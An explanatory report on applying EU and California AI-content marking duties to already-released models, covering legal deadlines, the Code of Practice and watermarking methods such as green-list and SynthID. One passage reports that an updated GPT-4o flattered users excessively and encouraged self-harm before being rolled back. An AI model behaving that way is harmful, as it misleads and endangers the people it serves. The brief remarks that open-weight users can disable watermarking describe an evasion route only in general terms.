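# Applying marking and disclosure duties to AI models that are already in circulation

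## Why is it hard to add marking to a model that has already been released?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video, and much of their output now passes for human work. Laws in the European Union, California, China and elsewhere therefore require signs of its origin. Marking means adding a machine-readable sign, in the content or attached to it, that AI generated or altered the content. Labelling means adding a notice that people can see or hear. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges companies that offer generative AI systems to have outputs "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and four other experts chaired the groups that produced the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting that duty.

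Developers released many generative models before any of these duties applied. Some run only on their operator's servers. Others are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their weights (the numbers that a network learns in training). Adding marking after release is hard mostly because the developer of an open-weight model no longer controls every copy of it.

### From developer to social platform

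According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft Asia released the Mage-Flow image model in July 2026. The model has 4 billion parameters and can generate images from text or edit existing ones. Microsoft put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models.

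An illustrator might download Mage-Flow and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small collection of chosen pictures, until it paints in a particular style. The illustrator might then upload the changed weights under a new name, and a small company might build a phone app around them. If someone asks the app for a photograph of a flooded high street, saves the result and posts it, the social platform may compress the file and show it to thousands of people who have never heard of Mage-Flow.

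Marking is hard to add after release because five parties handle the model or its output, and each controls something different. The developer could have changed the weights before release. Anyone who modifies the model can preserve or damage marking the developer built into the weights, perhaps without knowing it. The app maker runs the software that turns a request into a file. The user knows what the picture is for, and the platform decides what happens to the file after upload and what viewers see next to it.

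*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. Modification is very common. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Many of the people involved also have no legal department to rely on. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads on its platform in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

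The difference between a model and a system matters all along the chain. The model is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. The system is the product around it, which consists of the interface, the filters, and the software that runs the network and saves the picture. Mage-Flow is a model and the phone app is a system. Two people can run the same model in different systems, one of which marks every picture while the other marks none.

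EU law ties its duties mainly to AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, as the app maker does here. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, so the term covers a newspaper that illustrates an article with the app but not a teenager playing with it at home.

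### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface, so the operator can change it quickly. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. An operator can add marking the same way. Once the new software is running, every picture a customer requests is marked, whether or not the customer wants it to be.

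OpenAI could not add marking to the copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight language model, that people had already downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can make a model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but this does not change the copies that other people already hold.

Copies of a model can stay in circulation after the original is taken down. In 2024 Microsoft deleted the language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after release because its researchers had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The same year, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, where it had been the most popular image generator, with over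 6 million downloads in a month. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that it was still available on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. It later returned to Hugging Face in Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive that includes a file identical to the original.

Microsoft's copy of Mage-Flow is also no longer on Hugging Face, but a volunteer with no connection to the company has posted an unmodified copy, citing the MIT licence as permission. Even if Microsoft published a marked version, people could still download the unmarked one.

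A copy can remain available without many people using it. Comfy-Org keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 mainly for testing and describes it as several generations out of date. As people move to better models, the share of unmarked output may fall without a recall of the older ones, if the newer models carry marks. But this can be slow. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and still had those 6 million monthly downloads in 2024.

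Open-weight models are also now widely used. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026, and 79% of them used open models, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which draws on the same survey, generally uses "open" to mean that the weights can be downloaded. The 79% figure somewhat overstates what reaches the public, since only about half of those developers ran open models in finished products.

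### Ways of showing that AI made something

Signed metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, sound or document. The software that makes the file records that AI generated the content and when, then signs the record with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether somebody has changed it since. Content credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, work this way. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, and a screenshot of a picture is a new file without the old record. The Code of Practice acknowledges a further problem with downloaded models, because software running on a user's own machine may have no safe place to keep the secret key.

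A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, sound samples or choice of words that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot or a change of file format that would strip metadata. However, a detector generally works for only one watermarking technique, so somebody checking a picture of unknown origin may need to try many detectors. The Code of Practice treats text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) as too short to watermark with even basic reliability.

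Fingerprinting does not change the content. The operator stores a compact description of each output, designed to match even after moderate editing, and later compares suspect files against the stored descriptions. Logging is a simpler variant for text, in which the operator keeps the output word for word. Both methods require the operator to see the output, which a hosted service can do, but the developer of a downloaded model never sees what people make with it. Under the Code of Practice, both methods are optional extras, and neither is enough alone.

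Forensic detection does not need a mark. A detector, usually a trained classifier, looks for traces that generation tends to leave, such as statistical regularities in an image that a camera would not produce. It is therefore the only machine method here that could in principle identify content from old, unmarked models after users have shared it. The drafters of the Code of Practice did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and they allow companies to restrict its results to expert users.

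Finally, a visible label tells people directly that content is AI-generated. The EU offers a free icon built around the letters "AI", and audio can carry a short spoken notice at the start. Labelling requires no access to the model, so a newspaper can label a picture from a four-year-old open-weight model as easily as one from a new hosted service. But someone must know where the picture came from and be willing to disclose it.

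Because each method has gaps, the Code of Practice generally calls for marking images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark.

### Where a watermark can enter

A watermark is easiest to add after generation. Once the model has produced an image, a separate program slightly adjusts the pixels before saving the file. In this approach, called wrapper-level marking, the software around the model adds the mark and the model's weights stay unchanged. The program requires no information about the model, so it works as well with a model from 2022 as with a new one.

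The serving software can also add a watermark while the model generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. Before picking, the software can use a secret key to select some tokens and raise their probabilities. Watermarked text then contains noticeably more of these tokens than ordinary text, where they appear about as often as chance predicts, and a detector that has the key can measure the excess. This method doesn't change the model's weights either, because the software adjusts the probabilities after the model has computed them.

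Both methods depend on who runs that software. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenMarkX* that a customer of a hosted text service gets watermarked text and has no chance to intervene, while someone who downloads the weights chooses the program that picks the tokens and can choose one without the watermarking step. Casper and colleagues make the same point about safety tools in general. A developer can usefully publish them with the weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off.

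The remaining place to put a watermark is in the weights themselves. In the approach that Xue and colleagues build on, a "teacher" model generates text with the watermark switched on, and a "student" model is trained to imitate it until the student favours the same tokens unaided. The developer then releases the student, whose ordinary output is watermarked without a separate step that someone could leave out, although later fine-tuning can weaken the watermark.

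Adding an in-weights watermark to a model already in circulation, though, requires new weights. The developer has to train a marked version and persuade people to switch to it, and they may see little reason to. If Microsoft changed Mage-Flow, the illustrator's fine-tuned copy and the app built on it would stay the same. The app maker could still add a watermark after generation, which is often the most practical option for an old model, but this covers only that app. Nothing technical forces someone running the same weights at home to add one.

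### Detection errors and missing marks

A watermark detector computes a score for each item and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

Xue and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that about 1% of human-written passages of 200 tokens would be flagged by mistake. At that false positive rate, it caught 92% of watermarked texts. Suppose a publisher runs a detector with those rates over 10,000 submissions, of which 100 come from the watermarked model. It flags 92 of the 100, along with 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the 191 flagged submissions do not carry the watermark. If half of the submissions had been watermarked, nearly 99% of the flags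 would have been right. Flags are less reliable when marked items are rarer, so a platform that checks millions of mostly unmarked files needs a false positive rate far below 1%.

The unflagged texts are harder to interpret because the detector checks for only one model's watermark. Only 8 of the 9,809 unflagged texts carry that watermark, but the others may not all be human-written. If 2,000 of the submissions came from other models, with a different watermark or none, about 1,980 of those would also be unflagged, and roughly one in five unflagged texts would be AI-generated.

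Content without a mark may therefore still be AI-generated. The model may have been released without marking, or the user may have run a copy that left out the watermarking step. A screenshot may have removed the metadata, the text may have been too short to carry a detectable watermark, or the checker may have used the wrong detector. As long as unmarked open-weight models remain in wide use, a missing mark is weak evidence that a person made the content. It would become better evidence if nearly all generative systems marked their output and the marks nearly always survived.

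## What do the laws require of systems that were already on the market?

In the EU, providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. Old and new systems now have the same duty. The extension depended on the age of the system, not the model inside it, so an app launched in September 2026 on a 2024 model got no extra time. Pictures, audio and video made before 2 August 2026 don't need marks. California gave older systems no comparable extension.

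### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's transparency rules. Under Article 50(1), providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a customer-service chatbot could do this by displaying a notice at the start of each conversation.

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make sure that others can detect it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as two separate requirements, so a provider that marks every picture but offers no way to read the mark has not complied. The duty does not cover some law enforcement systems, or tools that only help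 with standard editing or leave the input substantially the same. The Commission also excludes source code, very short output such as single words and captions, and data that only machines will read. The provider of a coding assistant therefore has to mark essays the assistant writes, but not programs.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A quick grammar check by an editor does not count as review. Special rules apply to deepfakes in artistic, satirical and fictional works. The remaining duty, in Article 50(3), concerns emotion recognition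 and biometric categorisation.

### Four extra months for marking

All of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for all systems, including those already on the market. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* by the law firm White & Case. The Commission wanted to give older generative systems until 2 February 2027 to start marking. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to set the deadline at 2 December 2026 instead, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. They announced the deal on 7 May 2026.

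Parliament formally adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. A company that had planned around the extension since May could not be legally certain of it until then.

A new Article 111(4) gave providers of generative systems that "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December 2026 to take "the necessary steps" to comply with Article 50(2). The stated purpose of the four-month extension was to let providers adapt without disrupting the market.

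The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extra time applied only to marking and detection, not to other transparency duties such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. From 2 August, a chatbot launched in 2025 therefore had to tell people that it was AI, although its provider could leave its text unmarked until December.

The law and the guidelines also differ slightly. Article 111(4) refers only to systems "placed on the market", while the Commission's guidelines also apply the extension to systems "put into service", such as a chatbot that a public authority has built for its own use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But this difference affects only providers' conduct between August and December 2026.

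Older high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, get much more generous treatment than old generative systems, which only received a later deadline. Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start don't have to follow those rules until someone significantly changes their design.

### Content made before the rules applied

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they were to apply only from formal adoption, once the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission has since published translations, and its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted. In July, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026)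 already expected national authorities to use the text as their main reference.

Providers don't have to mark images, audio or video that their systems generated before 2 August, and deployers don't have to label deepfakes generated before that date. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication also matters. An article that an AI system wrote in June needs no label if a company published it in July, but needs one if the company published it in October without human review.

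The European Commission encourages companies that hold or share old, unlabelled deepfakes to label them anyway. It does not expect disproportionate effort, such as searching existing content databases or changing packaging that is already printed.

### Three cases

For example, a company may have launched an image service in 2025 that it runs on its own servers. Because the service was on the market before 2 August 2026, the company could leave its pictures unmarked until 2 December. It now has to mark new pictures, which it can do in its own software after the model has generated them. The guidelines let providers mark output at any stage, so the company does not need to retrain or replace the model.

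It is less clear whether pictures that this service made between August and December need marks, because the guidelines' rule on old content covers only what was generated before 2 August. The natural reading is that they don't, since the company had no duty to mark them when the service made them. But the pictures could still need labels. A travel agency that used the service in October to make a convincing fake photograph of a real beach had to label it when it published the advertisement, even though the file carried no mark.

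Suppose a small company launched an image app in September 2026 using an open-weight model from 2024. The app had to mark its pictures from the first day, because providers must meet the Article 50 duties by the time they put a system on the market. The company can rely on marks from the model's developer or buy a marking tool from another company, but it remains responsible for the result. A competitor that launched an app on the same model in July would have had until December to start marking. In October, the two apps could have been running identical weights, but only the newer one would have had to mark its pictures.

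A picture made in June 2026 needs neither a mark nor a label, even if its owner first publishes it in December. But if the owner uses an AI tool in December to put a different person in the picture, the result is new AI-manipulated content, and the tool's provider must mark it. The exemption for older pictures may be hard to enforce because an unmarked picture often carries no reliable evidence of when it was made. Someone could generate a deepfake in December with an old open-weight model and claim that it dates from June.

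### Models, modified systems and updates

Article 111(4) gave extra time to AI systems because Article 50(2) applies to AI systems. According to the European Commission, Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, although the Commission encourages their developers to build marking in. A model released in 2024 therefore never had its own marking deadline, or an extension that could cover apps built with it later. A complete system needs marking even if it is free and open-source, but model weights published alone as a component do not fall under Article 50.

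A company that modifies someone else's system can also lose the extra time given to older systems. If a company trains an existing image generator on new data and offers it under its own name, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new system. A company that did this in October 2026 would have had to mark the output at once, while the provider of the original system would still have had until December.

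It is less clear whether a provider lost the relief by updating its own system during the four months, for instance by putting a much better model into an image service from 2025. The lawmakers kept a test for significant changes to high-risk systems in Article 111(2) but left it out of Article 111(4), in the same amending regulation. That makes it harder to argue, by analogy with high-risk systems, that a significant change ended the relief.

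Since 2 December, this question has mattered only for output from those four months. Providers must now mark their systems' output, even if they haven't updated those systems. The Commission also expects providers to keep improving their marking and detection as the technology develops.

### How far "technically feasible" excuses an old system

Marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Under the guidelines, a solution is feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology in the system's architecture and operating environment. An old system is therefore not excused just because it was designed without marking in mind. Providers don't have to use methods that are still experimental or not yet on the market.

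Whether marking is feasible does not depend on how much money or expertise the provider has. A two-person company cannot call watermarking infeasible just because it has no engineer who knows how to do it. Article 50(2) separately allows for the costs of implementation, but the Commission accepts weaker marking, or none, only in narrow cases. One is an AI system built into a car's navigation, where technical measures keep the output from leaving the product.

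The qualifier therefore does little to help the 2025 image service. Software that adds a watermark to a finished picture already exists, and the company controls every file before the customer receives it. The provider of a complete image generator that people have downloaded to their own computers has a better argument, because no available technique lets it change those copies. It can still publish an updated version that adds marks. That is probably the least that "the necessary steps" would involve, but Article 111(4) does not define the phrase.

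EU lawmakers did address this problem in another part of the Omnibus, the ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Under the explanatory text on that ban, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on a system's release and distribution strategy, with open-source releases given as an example. Lawmakers included no similar passage about marking.

### What the Code of Practice counts as enough

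The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes in much more detail what a provider should do. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could in principle keep every commitment and still lose a case. The Omnibus notes that codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity.

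The main advantage of signing the Code is more predictable supervision. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have kept their commitments, and may reduce a fine because of measures taken under the Code. Providers that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough. The European Commission suggests that they compare these methods with the Code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

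Under the Code, images, audio and video need two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. So does text in a PDF, Word document or web page, since those formats can hold metadata too. A watermark alone is enough for free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply that someone can copy and paste. Providers may also use one technique instead of two if they can prove it works at least as well.

Marking text is a newer practice for many companies. In August 2026, Anthropic described how it would mark the text its Claude models write (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

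The Code also commits providers to testing whether their marks survive ordinary handling. For pictures, this includes compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing followed by scanning. Audio marks should survive pitch changes and re-recording from a speaker, and text marks should survive word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto something else.

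These requirements have no numerical threshold. The Code calls for "low error rates" without giving a maximum, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own benchmarks and industry practice. Two companies could therefore both report that they follow the Code while their detectors perform very differently.

Providers must offer a detector, generally free of charge. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the Code must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, add a public signal to the content to show which detector to use, or run a shared detection service. The Code also allows other solutions with a comparable result. Until then, someone checking a picture may still have to try one detector after another, even though older systems have had to mark their output since December.

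The Code also requires a provider that replaces its detector to make sure the new one can read its earlier marks. If the provider closes down or stops offering its own detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

### Enforcement since 2 December

Companies that fail to mark AI-generated content can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Some Chinese news reports gave the maximum as 7%. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, explains that the 7% maximum applies to the ban on non-consensual intimate images, which took effect on the same day as the marking duty.

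The authority that enforces the duty depends partly on who made the model. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including a small company's app built on somebody else's open-weight model.

Some of those national authorities may not be ready. Poland's AI office started work on 28 October 2026 and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技. It can inspect companies, order them to fix problems or stop using a system, and impose fines. The outlet also reported on 2 December that common EU standards for marking and detection were still being drafted, so providers of older systems reached their deadline without the more exact guidance on compliance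 that those standards would have provided.

### California's dates

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and India's since 20 February 2026. California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The California law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the legislature delayed it in 2025 through an amendment, AB 853. The delay applied to every company the Act covers, so a large image service launched in 2023 had to comply on the same day as one launched in the summer of 2026.

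The Act is narrower than Article 50(2). It covers companies that produce generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, and its marking duties apply to images, video and audio but not to text. These companies must include a hidden disclosure in the content, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The 2025 image service would have to mark its pictures under both laws if it exceeded the user threshold. The small company's September app would probably fall only under the EU law.

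From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also check the content people share for provenance data and show users what they find. Websites that host generative systems for download have new duties from the same date. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must let users include provenance information in what they capture. This rule covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, so manufacturers don't have to update cameras that people already own.

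These later dates are less certain than the EU's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also singled out state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI companies to disclose information. Opponents of mandatory marking could try to make the same First Amendment argument.

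## Can marking be added around a model without changing it?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add marking without changing the model, even if the model is several years old. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from Claude Opus 3, a language model released in 2024, now carries a watermark. Anthropic's method affects how the software chooses among the model's candidate words, so the weights don't need to change. The approach is much less dependable when people run a model on their own computers, because they can use software that leaves the marking out.

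### Marking a picture in a hosted service

Suppose a company runs an image service on its own servers, using an open-weight model from 2024. After the model generates a picture, the company's software runs the pixels through a watermarking program, saves the result as a file and attaches signed metadata before sending it to the customer. The watermark has to come first because the signature covers the finished picture, and any later change to the pixels would invalidate it.

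If the company uses fingerprinting, it also stores a compact description of the marked picture. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* limits such records to the output and gives users some control over what the company keeps and for how long.

The app can then show a notice that AI made the picture. Unlike a notice on the screen, a label drawn into the picture stays with it when the customer downloads it. The Code encourages providers to offer a button that lets customers add such a label if they choose. Some companies add one without giving users a choice. *AI Watermarking* (2026) gives the examples of Meta, which puts a visible mark on the photorealistic images it generates, and Snapchat, which adds a small ghost icon.

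Finally, the company needs a detector. It can publish a specification that lets others build one, release a program for people to run themselves, or offer an online service. Under the Code, the result should show whether it comes from metadata or a watermark, and the provider of an online detector must delete uploaded content straight after the check. If the detector is expensive to run, providers with fewer than 1 million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, except journalists, researchers and the authorities.

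### How a watermark gets into a finished picture

A digital picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, usually between 0 and 255. A simple watermarking program changes only the last binary digit of some of these numbers, so that 150 might become 151. Nobody can see the difference, but a program given the positions of those digits can read them as a message. Saving the picture as a JPEG alters many of the same digits and usually destroys the message. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes a more robust method, which hides the message in the broader patterns that image compression works with but takes more computation.

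Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one that contains the watermark. A decoder estimates whether the watermark is present in a picture, without needing the original. Developers usually train such a pair together and distort the encoder's pictures before passing them to the decoder, so that it learns to find the watermark after compression or cropping. The watermark can also hold a short message, such as which model made the picture.

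*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with the system it describes. The encoder alters a finished picture, so any flaw it introduces goes directly to the customer.

Google relies mainly on human judgement to measure image quality because it found automated measures unreliable. In one comparison, raters looked for visible flaws in marked and unmarked images. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, caused fewer flaws than competing methods, and its decoder missed fewer marks after editing. Google ran this comparison itself. The detection result is also an average over many kinds of editing, so the watermark may do considerably worse against some of them.

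For that comparison, Gowal and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. That is ten times stricter than the 1% common in research on text, but a platform checking a million unmarked pictures would still get about 1,000 false alarms.

Adding the watermark should take little extra time. Google aims to add less than 10% to the time needed to generate a picture. Reading watermarks could take more computing overall, because a company marks a picture once, while social networks and search engines may check it many times. They would also have to check all the pictures that carry no mark.

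### The green-list test for text

The serving software can watermark text by favouring secretly chosen tokens as the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with "green" and "red" lists. At each step, the software uses the previous token and a secret rule to split the model's vocabulary at random into the two lists, which can be equal in size. It then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for each green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

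The lists change at every step because the previous token changes. A detector that has the secret rule can rebuild the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens.

In a passage of 200 tokens, a writer who knows nothing about the lists would use about 100 green tokens. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, it calculates

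z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The count is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. By the usual approximation, only about 1 in 90,000 unmarked passages of this length would score as high. The probability that this passage is unmarked is a different figure, because it also depends on how common marked text is among the passages being checked.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which means at least 129 green tokens out of 200. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would exceed this threshold, so a publisher checking a million of them could expect about 30 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at a false positive rate of 1%.

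The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, but real text often repeats word pairs. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that contains the full name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from one toss. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

Short texts are harder to test because they contain less evidence. If 26 of the 40 tokens in a brief message are green, the share is 65%, as in the longer passage, but z is only about 1.9. A detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the message, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would raise the false alarm rate to around 3% for messages of that length.

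Predictable text is hard to mark at any length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a bonus of 2, which multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99%, the bonus raises the chance of a green alternative only from 1% to about 7%. The software could use a larger bonus, but it would then start putting wrong names into sentences and errors into computer code.

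In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small language model, to generate about 500 passages of 200 tokens from prompts taken from news-like web pages. On average, about 160 tokens per passage were green. The detector identified 98.4% of the passages, including all of the 375 least predictable. Some of the passages it missed were texts the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

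### What SynthID's text watermark costs and catches

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities, which can slightly reduce quality. Google has used a different method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the preceding tokens, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which higher scores win. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high.

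One setting of SynthID-Text leaves the probabilities for any single answer unchanged, but answers to the same question may become more alike if the watermarking key never changes. A stronger setting alters the probabilities, which makes the watermark easier to detect.

Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million marked and unmarked live Gemini responses and found no difference. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran this comparison itself and published only overall results. They tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in the gentler setting, on the open-weight models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

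For prose, every model answered each of 500 questions once with the watermark and twice without. The two unmarked answers showed how much answers differ anyway when the software makes different random choices. The watermark made no more difference than those random choices did. Another language model judged the pairs, rating most as ties and choosing the marked answer in about half of the rest. This comparison had no human judges.

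For code, they used 364 programming problems and generated ten programs for each. The results were less even:

| Result in Nemecek and colleagues' test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked programs that worked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked programs that worked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The difference for Gemma could easily be chance, but the 3-point drop for Llama was probably real. Watermark detection in code barely worked for either model. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the software had few real choices to make.

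The detection rates for prose are measured at a 1% false positive rate. The Code expects providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and at that length this detector missed 61% of marked answers. Google also publishes a detector trained on examples, which might do better than the simple average that Nemecek and colleagues used. The much higher figure for the green-list method comes from a different model and different prompts, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a watermark that does not change the model's probabilities is generally harder to detect.

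### Extending the watermark to older Claude models

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text. When the model has several good options for the next word, the software normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark on, it uses a secret key and the preceding words instead. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), this adds no tokens, barely affects speed and had no effect on quality in internal tests. Anthropic also says the watermark is sparser in factual passages and code. If Claude only proofreads someone's essay, the few words it corrects may not carry enough of the watermark to detect.

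Some users objected strongly when Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a tool should not give up even a tiny amount of quality to hide clues about where text came from. No experiment can fully answer that objection, because some effects will always be too small to measure. But the tests on open models suggest that readers of ordinary prose would not notice a difference. The concern about code is harder to dismiss, given the result for Llama.

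Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the question for Claude, because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark or disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders also cannot tell whether the software switches the watermark off completely for very predictable text. Anthropic could resolve much of the argument about quality by releasing matching outputs, which would be easy to produce.

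Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid watermarking. OpenAI built a text watermark but explained in 2024 why it had chosen not to release it. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried a watermark. If only one company had marked its text, it might have lost customers to competitors. That risk is smaller now that the same legal duty covers all of them in the EU.

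Anthropic added its watermark to new models first and then to older ones. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle*, reported that the watermark would reach Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November, though it might arrive a few days later on Amazon's cloud service. By early December, Anthropic's list also included Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 3.

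On six of the older models, however, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k. Temperature controls how readily the model picks less likely words, and the other two settings limit how many candidates it considers. Developers who build products on Claude often adjust these settings. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic advised customers who rely on the watermark for legal compliance to keep the defaults. A company that runs a writing app on Sonnet 4.5 with a lower temperature could therefore be publishing unmarked text without realising it, even though Anthropic lists the model as supported.

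Anthropic has a free online tool that lets anyone check the signed metadata on files that Claude makes. Its text detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses, so most people who read Claude's text cannot check it for the watermark. The Code allows this kind of restriction for free-form text because detection results are less reliable.

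### When people run the software themselves

A developer who downloads a language model can use the same kind of watermark, but has to switch it on. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the watermark as working with any language model without changes to the model.

Even if a user is willing to watermark text, a newspaper or social platform can't detect the watermark without the key that the software used to make it. The user could publish the key, but that would also make the watermark easier to forge. A hosted service avoids this problem by keeping the key private on its own servers and checking texts for other people.

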